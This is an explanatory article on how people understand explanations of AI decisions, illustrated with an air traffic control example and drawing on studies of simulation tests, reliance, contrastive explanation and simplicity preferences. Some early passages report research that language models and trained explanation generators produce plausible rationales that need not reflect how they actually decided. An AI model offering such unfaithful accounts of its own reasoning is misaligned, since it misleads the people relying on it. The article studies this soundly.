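# What Makes Explanations of AI Decisions Easy for People to Understand

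## What an explanation of an AI decision is and how understanding is measured

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an AI system gave a certain output, meant for a particular person, such as a patient whose scan a program has flagged or an engineer looking for a fault in the program. Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data and store what they learn as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Explainable AI researchers build methods that turn part of a system's calculation into words, scores or pictures. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, then test whether people understand these explanations, how quickly they do so, and whether their understanding of the system is accurate.

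The word "rationale", which often appears beside "explanation", can mean either the grounds on which a system reached its output or the account of those grounds that the system shows to a person. The account can misstate the grounds, and a person who sees only the account cannot easily tell.

### One decision, five explanations

In an invented example, Flight 12 and Flight 40 are cruising at the same altitude on crossing paths. On their current headings they will pass 3 nautical miles apart in six minutes, but the air traffic controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart. A computer system recommends that she turn Flight 12 left by 20 degrees. Engineers could present the reason for this recommendation to her in at least five forms.

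| Form | What the controller would see |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Predicted distance from Flight 40: +0.50. Storm to the right: +0.25. Traffic above: +0.15. Extra flying distance: −0.10. |
| Rule | If two flights at the same altitude will pass less than 5 miles apart within eight minutes, and there is a storm to the right, turn left. |
| Counterfactual explanation | If Flight 40 had been 1,000 feet higher, the system would have advised no turn. |
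| Similar past case | Last Tuesday two flights at the same altitude were on course to pass 3.4 miles apart, with a storm to the right. The system advised a left turn of 20 degrees. |
| Reasoning text | Flight 12 and Flight 40 will pass 3 miles apart in six minutes. Another flight is directly above Flight 12, so it cannot climb. A right turn leads into the storm. A left turn of 20 degrees takes it behind Flight 40 and leaves 7 miles between them. |

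Feature weights give each input a number showing how much it pushed the output one way or the other. Here a plus sign marks a push towards the left turn. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways to calculate these numbers. The simplest is to remove or mask one input at a time and record how much the output changes. The main limitation of such weights is that they treat each input separately. Sun gives the example of a program that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both, but a separate score for each word cannot show the match. Similarly, the altitude of Flight 40 matters only because Flight 12 is at the same altitude.

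Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared working methods for most of the other forms of explanation. Their rule method, Anchor, samples many variations on a case to find conditions under which the system will very probably give the same output. For counterfactuals, they searched for the fewest edits to the input that would change the output. Their similar cases came from a system that decides by comparison, storing typical examples and putting each new input in the class of the example it most resembles. If a system works in some other way, a past case is only an illustration that someone picked afterwards.

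A language model is a system trained to produce text. Its reasoning text is what it writes, step by step, before its answer. This text looks much like a justification the model writes after the answer, and the controller could not tell the two apart on her screen.

### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, whether or not anyone can follow it. Suppose the system learned from records in which controllers in this sector nearly always turned flights left, and that it would have advised the same turn without the storm. The sentence about the storm would then be clear and believable but false. A printout of every multiplication the system performed would be entirely faithful but useless to the controller.

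*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on programs that process language, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. In one design it describes, engineers train a text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to a system that makes decisions. The generated explanations read well because they imitate human ones, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the system made its decision. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' training also favours plausible explanations of their own answers over faithful ones.

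Faithfulness comes in degrees because, as Sun points out, every explanation simplifies the calculation behind it. Sun adds another quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person do what she is trying to do. The addition is useful because "plausible" can mean either convincing or understandable. A controller who knows that the storm has already moved away will understand the sentence about it and reject the advice for that reason, so the explanation has helped her without convincing her.

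### Measuring whether someone has understood

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish two forms of understanding: comprehension, or knowing that something is so, and enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. An air traffic controller with shallow comprehension knows that the system recommends a turn because two flights will pass too close. With deep comprehension, she also knows how it weighs distance against weather. Her enabledness would show in what she does when the advice looks odd. Buschmeier and colleagues note that an explanation can also leave a false impression of understanding, so researchers need tests that do not rely on people's own reports of how well they understand.

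One such test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the system's output for a new case. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a simple version in which people see an input with its explanation and say what the system will output, whether or not that output is correct. But many explanations reveal the output. For example, anyone who reads that the storm favoured a left turn can guess that the output is "left turn".

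Hase and Bansal redesigned the test to close this loophole. Their participants studied 16 examples with the system's outputs, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. Any gain had to come from learning something general about the system. Participants also couldn't do well by solving the task themselves, because the researchers balanced the cases in which the system was right and wrong. Someone who always gave the true answer would do no better than chance. The 32 participants were undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, and the systems classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. None of the five explanation methods clearly improved forward simulation, but the margins of error ran from about 9 to 12 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

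In counterfactual simulation, a person answers questions about changes to a case they have already seen. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person must name a change to the input that would flip the output. For example, they might say what would have to be different for the system to leave Flight 12 alone. Hase and Bansal changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, which is easier to score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also has people predict the new output. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, explanations that showed a similar case raised accuracy on this test by 9.5 percentage points, from a baseline of about 63%.

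The score also depends on which changes the experimenter picks. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer altered versions of a yes-or-no question. Seeing the model's own explanations raised their overall accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the altered question spelled out some background facts, but fell slightly on one set of questions written by another language model. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because a persuasive detail in the explanation misled them.

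Both simulation tests measure a person's mental model, the internal picture of a system's behavior that she uses to predict it. Neither test can establish that the explanation is faithful, and Hong and Roth state that an account made up after the fact may still help people predict. A good score also does not show that the person will decide well, since a controller can predict that the system will output "left" without knowing whether left is safe.

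Decision accuracy, the share of right decisions that a person makes with the AI's help, comes closer to what employers and patients care about. Experimental results also conflict most openly on this measure. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, Haag tried to reconcile studies that had reported gains, negligible effects and losses. Part of the difficulty is that a person can reach the same accuracy by understanding the AI's advice or by copying it. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice are right, a person who accepts them all makes 90 right decisions. Someone who rejects 8 of the 10 wrong pieces, but also rejects 8 right ones, makes 90 right decisions too.

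These two people differ in how they rely on the system. Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. The controller who accepts everything overrelies in all 10 cases where the AI is wrong and never underrelies. Her colleague overrelies in 2 of those 10 cases and underrelies in 8 of the 90 where the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that count such errors. They argue that neither a person's trust, which is an attitude, nor her rate of agreement with the AI can replace the count. She may distrust a system and follow it anyway because she has no alternative. Most of the studies had people work in steps, typically deciding alone before they saw the advice, so that researchers could see whether it changed their decisions. The counts don't show why people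 accept or reject advice, since a person who rejects bad advice may have spotted the flaw or may just be suspicious of everything. Counting errors also requires the experimenter to know which advice was right, but in a real traffic conflict several different turns may be safe.

Although response time is easy to record, it is hard to interpret alone. A person who answers in two seconds may have understood the explanation at once or skipped it, and researchers can tell which only by also measuring correctness. Self-report, in which people rate how clear or satisfying they found an explanation, shows whether they like it and would want to use it, but it is a poor guide to understanding. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. In Hong and Roth's study, participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale while their accuracy barely changed.

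### Who needs the explanation, and how long they have

An AI expert knows how AI systems work but may know nothing about aircraft. A domain expert, such as a radiologist who reads scans, is skilled in the task the AI advises on but need not know how AI works. An operator supervises or acts on a system's output while the situation is still developing. The controller is both a domain expert and an operator, since "operator" describes her situation rather than her knowledge.

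Doshi-Velez and Kim list expertise and time as separate influences on what a person needs from an explanation. They suggest that expertise shapes the chunks a person thinks in, where a chunk is a group of items the mind handles as one unit. Time limits how much a person can take in. A nurse at a bedside or an engineer in a running plant must understand quickly, while a scientist may study a model's output for days.

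Expertise and available time vary independently. When the controller receives the advice, she has six minutes and must also maintain her situation awareness, her grasp of what all her flights are doing and will do next. If she reviews the incident the following morning, her expertise is the same, but she can spend an hour on the reasoning text. The time available also varies for people without expertise. A driver whose car suddenly hands back control has seconds, while someone whose bank has refused a loan can reread the letter all week.

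Experiments seldom cover all of these combinations. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Doshi-Velez and Kim defend simplified tasks with lay volunteers as a cheap way to study general questions, including which explanations people understand best under severe time limits. Only tests with working controllers can show whether the answers hold for them.

### From engineers' intuition to experiments

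Engineers were already building explanations into the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. When machine learning took over, they mostly relied on intuition about what would be clear, a standard that Doshi-Velez and Kim summed up in 2017 as "you'll know it when you see it". Other researchers then called for explanations to be based on the study of people. The computer scientist Tim Miller published a synthesis of social science research on explanation in 2019, and Srinivasan and Chander (2020) surveyed cognitive science in *Explanation Perspectives from the Cognitive Sciences*. Practice has been slow to follow. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Their keyword search may have missed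 some, but even several times that number would be a small share. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, concludes that evaluation is still too technical and pays too little attention to what users need.

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li, Peters and colleagues, 2026, *Information Systems Frontiers*) reviews 107 experiments and arranges their measures along a causal chain. The features of an explanation affect what people perceive and think, including their trust and mental effort. These affect what people do, such as accepting advice or catching an error, and their actions affect the result of the task. The review also distinguishes how people perceive an explanation from how they perceive the system behind it. For example, a controller may understand everything an explanation says about the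 storm and still be unable to predict the system's next piece of advice.

Explanations fairly consistently made AI systems easier to understand, or at least made them seem so, but their effects on trust and task performance were mixed. In some experiments, people performed better overall with explanations but became worse at catching the AI's errors. This would happen if explanations mainly made people accept advice more often from a system that is usually right.

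The review is a limited guide to people like the controller. Reinhard and colleagues searched 20 leading outlets in information systems and human-computer interaction, which probably leaves out much of the research on pilots and plant operators. Many of the experiments used mock-ups instead of a working AI, and few dealt with systems that generate text or act on their own. Experimenters had studied domain expertise more often than any other user trait, and had paid much less attention to the task, including how hard it was and how serious the consequences of the decision could be.

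## Which causes people expect an explanation to name

The left turn that the system recommended for Flight 12 has many causes. Flight 40 is at the same altitude, another flight is directly above, a storm lies to the right, the rules require 5 miles of separation, and at some point an engineer chose the records from which the system learned. When people explain events to one another, they leave out nearly all of the causes. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) drew on more than 250 publications to work out which ones they mention. This was the first version of a synthesis that was published in a journal in 2019. He concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect to hear one or two causes, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

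### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Peter Lipton used "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the alternative the questioner has in mind. People seldom state the foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) includes the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

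The air traffic controller could have at least two foils in mind. If she asks why Flight 12 should turn left rather than carry straight on, the answer is Flight 40, which will otherwise pass within 3 miles. If she asks why it should turn left rather than right, the answer is the storm, which leaves clear air only to the left. Flight 40 doesn't answer this second question because it is a reason to turn either way. Both answers follow Lipton's rule that an explanation should name a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

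By this rule, some of the five explanations the controller might see are incomplete. The counterfactual explanation, that the system would have advised no turn if Flight 40 had been 1,000 feet higher, answers only her first question. The feature weights include both causes but don't show which question each one answers. Flight 40 has the largest weight, +0.50, and the storm has half that, so a controller who wonders "why left and not right?" and looks at the top of the list will find the wrong cause.

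An explanation can also be shorter when the foil is known. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of a software agent that fetches coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. A full answer to why it picked up its own staff card has six parts, including the colleague's absence from her office and a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. If the question is why it took its own card rather than someone else's, the answer has only two parts, that its own card was available and that it ranks using its own card higher. Winikoff tested such answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones and trusted the system more. In some situations, a full explanation did worse than no explanation.

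### Unusual causes and changeable ones

When several causes still separate the fact from the foil, people favour the abnormal ones. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the explosion, but oxygen is present at every launch and most shuttles have sound seals, so people name the faulty seals. The 5-mile rule is like the oxygen because every recommendation depends on it, and the controller would be puzzled to see it given as the reason for this one.

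People also favour causes that someone could have changed. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. Four things had delayed him, but only a stop at a bar was his own choice. When participants imagined how the story might have gone differently, they overwhelmingly removed that stop, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They were less inclined to remove a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him. The cause people pick also depends on whose viewpoint they take. After reading about a fatal car crash, people who imagined themselves as the victim's family tended to imagine undoing something the victim had done, such as taking an unusual route home, while those who took the side of the other driver's family more often chose something that driver had done.

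*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites growing evidence that speakers name the abnormal cause when an outcome needed both causes, and the normal one when either would have been enough. Suppose the system advises a left turn only when there is both a traffic conflict and a storm to the right. Conflicts are routine and storms are rare, so people would name the storm. If either were enough on its own, they would tend to name the conflict. An engineer deciding which cause an explanation should name therefore needs to know how the causes combine in the system, as well as how rare each one is.

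Statistics are poor substitutes for causes in an explanation. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam and learns that most students did, but still doesn't know what she got wrong. Similarly, if the controller were told that "the system advised a left turn in 90% of similar cases", she would learn how common the advice is but not why it is right for Flight 12.

### Explaining a machine by its parts, its purpose or its goals

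People also differ in the kind of cause they want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances a person can take towards an object, and each leads to a different explanation of the left turn.

| Stance | What the explanation refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Parts and processes | The positions of the two flights and the storm gave "left" a higher score than any other manoeuvre. |
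| Design | What the thing is for | The system exists to keep flights 5 miles apart, so it recommends a turn when two will pass closer. |
| Intentional | Beliefs and desires | The system wants to keep the flights apart and believes that the way to the right is blocked. |

People routinely take the intentional stance toward animals and computer programs as well as each other. They treat a social robot as if it were a character, even though they know it is a machine. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people who attribute human-like traits to a machine will also expect it to explain itself as a human would, in terms of goals and beliefs.

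When an action succeeds, people prefer explanations that name the goal behind it. In studies that Miller reviews, people thought "Fred was hungry" a better explanation of Fred's trip to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket". For failures they gave more weight to mechanisms and missing preconditions, since people don't intend to fail. If Fred wanted a coffee and didn't get one, the explanation is that he was short of money. These studies were about human actions, but the same pattern would make sense for machines. If the system sent Flight 12 into the storm, the controller would want to know that the weather feed had stopped updating. She would learn little from hearing that the system was trying to keep two flights apart.

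Whether an explanation that cites goals faithfully describes a system depends on how the system works. Winikoff's coffee agent stores its goals and preferences explicitly and uses them to choose its actions, so "it prefers kitchen coffee" describes the actual calculation. A system that learned from old flight records may have nothing corresponding to a wish to avoid storms. A controller who assumes it has one might expect the system to avoid hail too, even if it receives no data about hail.

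### "Because" and "if" in the blood-alcohol experiments

A cause can be worded as "he was over the limit because he drank 4 units" or as "if he had drunk 3, he would have been under it". In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared the two using SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, hours of drinking and whether their stomach was full. The 127 participants first predicted the app's verdict on 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the verdict with one of three kinds of sentence. They then took a forward simulation test, in which they predicted the verdict on 40 new people without feedback. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust, each out of 40 points.

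| Sentence shown | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: if John had drunk 3 units, not 4, he would have been under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description: John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The only difference in accuracy too large to put down to chance was between the counterfactual sentences and the plain descriptions. Counterfactual and causal sentences taught people about equally well, but people liked and trusted the counterfactual ones much more. Satisfaction ratings can therefore mislead designers about how well an explanation teaches. The gap may reflect the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. But people also have some reason to prefer the counterfactual sentences.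 Warren and colleagues point out that the causal sentence repeats a number the person has already seen, while the counterfactual adds a second value on the other side of the limit.

The kind of cause mattered more than the wording. In all three groups, people predicted better from facts with two possible values (gender and whether the stomach was full) than from facts with many (weight and drinking time). With practice, they improved only on the two-valued facts. Warren and colleagues suggest that a bank might therefore do better to tell an applicant that her credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6.

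Later experiments separated predicting an app's verdict from deciding for oneself. About half the participants used SafeLimit, and the rest used ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. In the first experiment, 177 people rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations and then predicted their app's verdict on 16 new cases. They again rated counterfactual sentences as more helpful but predicted no better with them. In the next, 173 people imagined facing the new cases themselves and said whether they would drive or, with ChemSafe, handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactual sentences made decisions that matched their app's verdicts more often, but the effect was small and held for only 8 of the 16 cases, while causal sentences did better in 6.

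The counterfactual ("he would have been over if he had drunk on an empty stomach") worked better when the verdict was safe, such as being under the limit, and the causal sentence ("he was over because he drank on an empty stomach") worked better when it was unsafe. Both sentences mention the dangerous result, which may be what people remember when they make their own decision. When the experimenters reversed the apps' verdicts so that they were all wrong, the wording made no reliable difference.

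SafeLimit has only two verdicts, so the foil is always clear, and anyone who asks why John is over the limit must mean "rather than under it". When a system has more possible outputs, counterfactual and contrastive explanations differ. A counterfactual explanation changes an input, such as the altitude of Flight 40, while a contrastive explanation compares two outputs, such as a left turn and a right turn.

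### How naming one cause affects belief in others

A person who finds the lawn wet in the morning may think the new sprinkler caused it. If she then hears that it rained overnight, she tends to credit the rain and doubt the sprinkler, although both could have wet the grass. Psychologists call this causal discounting, and it can mislead the user of an AI system in two ways. Suppose the airspace to the right of Flight 12 is both stormy and closed, but the display shows only the storm. The controller may conclude that the storm is the only obstacle and turn the next flight right as soon as the weather clears. If she already knows about the closure, she may instead doubt that the storm mattered and suspect that the explanation is wrong.

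People are less likely to infer an effect from a cause when they think of other conditions the effect depends on, which is called inference suppression. Most people who hear "if there was lightning, there was a forest fire" and then "there was lightning" conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do so if they also hear that a fire needs dry leaves, because this brings to mind a counterexample in which lightning strikes but the leaves are damp and there is no fire. People can also recall such conditions for themselves. A SafeLimit user who reads that someone was over the limit because he drank 6 units may remember that food slows the absorption of alcohol, and so hesitate to predict the same verdict for the next person who drank 6.

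That hesitation is often sensible, because 6 units may well not be enough on a full stomach. But it means a true explanation can fail to help people predict the system. Explanations can address this by stating whether the conditions users are likely to think of held, and whether the alternatives they might suspect were absent, as in "Flight 40 is at the same altitude, and the airspace to the left is open." The evidence for both effects comes mainly from short sentences about everyday events, so it is less certain how strong they are when people read explanations of AI decisions.

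### Contrast as a way of teaching

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations on a task with seven possible answers. Their 628 participants chose the best exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. For Natalie, a simulated AI recommended pilates. One group read a one-sided explanation that listed everything in favour of pilates. Another group read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates is better for flexibility. To find this alternative, or foil, the researchers had trained a second model on laypeople's choices to predict the mistake a person was likely to make.

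Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. On the last five, the contrastive group got 47% right, compared with 39% for the one-sided group and 32% for people who never had an AI, adjusted for their earlier scores. The contrastive group had learned something about exercise from the contrast and remembered it at least until the end of the session.

Contrastive explanations did not improve participants' decisions while the AI was helping. Both groups were right in a little under 60% of cases, and both followed the AI in 58% of the cases where it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their own design contributed to this overreliance. Whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the explanation compared it with a worse one, which made bad advice look good. A contrast helps people catch an error only if it includes the better option. The participants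 were online workers with no special knowledge of exercise, and experts may learn less from such contrasts or resent the suggestion that they were about to make a common mistake.

### Guessing the foil

All of this assumes that the system knows what the user expected. Defaulting to "why this rather than not this?" doesn't solve the problem, because Lipton showed that a proper answer would have to include every cause. Some philosophers also deny that every "why" question has a foil, meaning an alternative the asker has in mind. They hold that people are sometimes just curious about how something came about.

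Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess each other's foils, the alternatives they have in mind when they ask "why?" About 50 participants read 15 versions of short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window, and chose the foil they thought someone asking "why?" had in mind. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was most similar to what happened, and what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. This is a problem for existing methods, which commonly take the foil to be the alternative closest to the system's output, as Buçinca and colleagues note. The closest alternative to a 20-degree left turn might be a 15-degree left turn, but the controller is more likely to be wondering about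 a right turn or no turn.

Language models can make the guess with moderate success. On the same stories, GPT-5.2, a model from 2025, picked people's most common choice in 10 of 15 cases, and the older Llama-3.1-70B did so in 12. Random picking would give about 5. A wrong guess may do little harm. In the exercise experiment, people who saw a randomly chosen foil scored 41% afterwards, and the gap between them and the group with predicted foils was only marginally significant. This may not hold in medicine or aviation, because a random exercise was often a reasonable choice for the fictional person, while a random treatment or aircraft manoeuvre would usually be absurd.

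Designers can also avoid guessing the foil. Buçinca and colleagues had one group choose an exercise first, then used that choice as the foil. These participants learned about as much as those with predicted foils, but they felt less competent and less free to choose. When the foil is unknown, Winikoff includes every factor that would answer any plausible version of the question, which loses some of the brevity that made contrast attractive. For the controller, a display could offer three buttons, "no turn", "right turn" and "climb", and show one short reason for whichever she pressed.

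### When the expected cause is not the real one

A harder problem arises when the cause people want played no part in the decision. Even if the system only learned from old records to turn left, the storm still meets every criterion people use to select a cause, because it is unusual, relevant and a reason to turn left rather than right. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. He also observes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, a convincing account could sometimes matter more than the true cause, even though the listener asked in order to understand.

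The exercise experiment used such justifications. For each of the AI's wrong recommendations, the researchers took the exercise that laypeople would most likely have chosen, then derived reasons for it from a model of an expert's judgement. The reasons participants read had therefore not produced the recommendation, yet participants still followed it more than half the time.

People's preferences about causes are a good guide to which of a system's real causes an explanation should mention, but engineers have to test the system to find out what those causes are. Suppose a system advises an air traffic controller to turn a flight left when there is a storm nearby. Engineers can remove the storm from the input and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the correct answer to "why left rather than right?" is that the system learned from records in which flights there nearly always turned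 left. The controller may find this unsatisfying because it is a statistic rather than a reason, but she will know to check the weather herself.

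## How many causes an explanation should give

The system that advises the air traffic controller may take in dozens of facts about each flight, and many of them may have contributed to its recommending the left turn. Even when engineers know which ones did, they must decide how many to mention. Miller concluded that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes. Much of the evidence that people like short explanations comes from experiments about invented diseases, in which participants often chose a single cause even when two causes were more likely.

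### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured simplicity by counting causes. Her participants, students at an elite university, acted as doctors for an alien called Treda, who had sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying from a list.

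When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. This may have been sensible, because if the three diseases are equally common and fairly rare, an alien is more likely to have one than two. So in her second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. She varied the numbers so that the pair of diseases ranged from much less likely than the single disease to ten times as likely.

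To use rounder numbers, suppose 2% of people have disease A, which causes both symptoms. Diseases B and C cause one symptom each, and each independently affects 20% of people. Then a fifth of the people with B also have C, which is 4% of everyone, so the two-disease explanation is twice as likely as the single disease. At these odds, 67% of Lombrozo's students still chose the single disease.

In a third experiment, 108 students watched pictures of aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the numbers. The results were similar, except when the two explanations were almost equally likely.

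| Likelihood of the single disease compared with the pair | Chose the single disease after reading numbers | Chose it after watching test results |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 96% |
| Nine-tenths as likely | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as likely | 39% | 41% |

The students did respond to probability, since fewer of them chose the single disease as it became less likely. But in the second experiment, they chose as if they had initially believed one disease was about four times as likely as two (margin of error 2.3 to 6). By that estimate, only about half of people would accept the two-disease explanation in the example above if disease A affected 1% of people instead of 2%. In the third experiment, that ratio was about two to one.

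Students in the second experiment apparently didn't think to multiply the probabilities of the two diseases. Poor arithmetic does not explain the result, because most of them could multiply two probabilities when a separate problem asked them to, and those who could were hardly more likely to choose the pair. In a fourth experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for students by stating how many aliens had each pair of diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who faced the same odds without that help.

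Choosing a simple explanation also led people to overestimate how common its cause was. In the third experiment, when the pair was twice as likely, students who chose the single disease estimated that 19% of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%. If this happens with AI systems, a controller who accepts "the storm" as the whole reason for a turn may come to think storms are more common in her sector than they are.

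### Counting only unexplained causes

Counting causes can mislead when some of them explain others. Suppose a man is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. The insomnia and poor appetite may have arisen separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation that includes depression names three causes instead of two, but leaves only one of them unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, tested whether the total number of causes or the number of unexplained causes matters to people.

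They again used alien diseases. In one version, Hummel's disease could cause two other diseases, which together caused the symptoms but could also arise independently. Here 83% of participants preferred the explanation with all three diseases. In another version, Hummel's caused a second disease, which caused the symptoms. Adding Hummel's to this explanation lengthened it without reducing the number of unexplained causes, and only 44% chose the longer explanation, close to an even split. People who simply wanted fewer causes would have chosen the shorter explanation in both versions.

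Participants still preferred a shared cause when the evidence was against it. After seeing twice as many aliens whose two diseases arose independently as aliens who got both from Hummel's disease, 69% still blamed Hummel's. They also misremembered the numbers in a way that favoured Hummel's, and did so more when they chose an explanation before recalling the numbers, which suggests that committing to the explanation distorted their memory. The preference was weaker when Hummel's seldom led to the other two diseases. Pacer and Lombrozo excluded about half of the people they recruited for failing comprehension checks, so these results come from careful readers.

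An explanation of an AI decision could therefore include several facts without seeming complicated, as long as they share one cause. Suppose the storm blocks a right turn, has driven another flight into the space above Flight 12, and has pushed Flight 40 onto a crossing path. The controller would hear about three obstacles with one cause. Feature weights would list the obstacles separately, leaving her to work out the connection.

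### When people want more causes

Outside these puzzles, people often like complicated explanations. Zemla, Sloman, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado collected real explanations, many from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for simple answers. They expected people to rate the simpler explanations more highly but found the opposite, according to Improbable Research's *People's preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017). However, real explanations differ in more than their number of causes, and a longer one may also describe how the causes work. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo note in *Inside Ockham's Razor* that studies in which people rate complexity themselves mostly find a preference for complex explanations, while studies that count causes usually find a preference for simple ones.

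Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, proposed that people use two opposing rules of thumb, called opponent heuristics. A patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache might have a cold, which is common but doesn't account well for the stomach ache, or both an allergy and a stomach virus, a rarer combination that would account for both symptoms. On this theory, people assume that the causes in a simpler explanation are more likely to be present, but that those in a more complex explanation are more likely to produce what happened.

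Johnson and colleagues tested the two judgements separately, using elves with invented diseases. When asked which elf they were more likely to meet, participants favoured the one with a single disease by 2.19 points on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction. When asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, they favoured the one with two diseases by 1.41 points. In a further experiment, the preference for a single disease averaged 3.81 points when diseases always caused their symptoms, but about 2.5 points when they did so only 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers had made one disease and two equally likely to produce the symptoms, so a difference in the odds did not cause this change. They also found a stronger preference for simplicity with physical events than with social ones.

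It is less certain that more causes seem to fit the evidence better. *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022) found that people thought a single disease more likely than a pair to produce both symptoms (81% versus 66%). The researchers then reproduced their own result and the earlier one, and traced part of the difference to what the wording implied about whether one disease's symptoms tend to occur together.

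The preference for one cause also depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, compared three arrangements. The preference was strongest when the alternative was two causes that each explained a separate effect, as in the disease puzzles. It was modest when the two causes had to act together to produce one effect. When either of two causes would have been enough alone, people preferred to hear both. If this result carries over, the controller would like to hear that the airspace to the right is closed as well as stormy, which would also protect her from causal discounting.

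People may want several causes even when a question has an obvious contrast. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* found that people preferred a set of causes sufficient to produce an effect over the single factor that distinguished it from a case where the effect did not occur. This finding fits poorly with the rule that an explanation need only name what distinguishes the fact from the foil.

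### Why fewer causes please people

People may prefer simple explanations because they use simplicity to estimate probability when the real calculation is hard. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) tested this by asking 233 people to judge explanations of an alien's symptoms, and another 233 to do the same with the numbers needed to work out the probabilities. Without the numbers, people rated a single disease about 28 points more probable than a more complex explanation on a 100-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for each person's own estimates of how common the causes were and how reliably they produced the symptoms. With the numbers, this gap fell to 13 points. The gap in how satisfying people found the explanations barely changed, from 28 points to 24, so people seem to like simple explanations for some reason beyond their probability.

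Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that a shared cause is a compact way to store information. Someone who knows that depression is causing a man's insomnia and poor appetite has less to remember and knows what to treat. This would explain why their participants cared less about a shared cause that seldom produced its effects.

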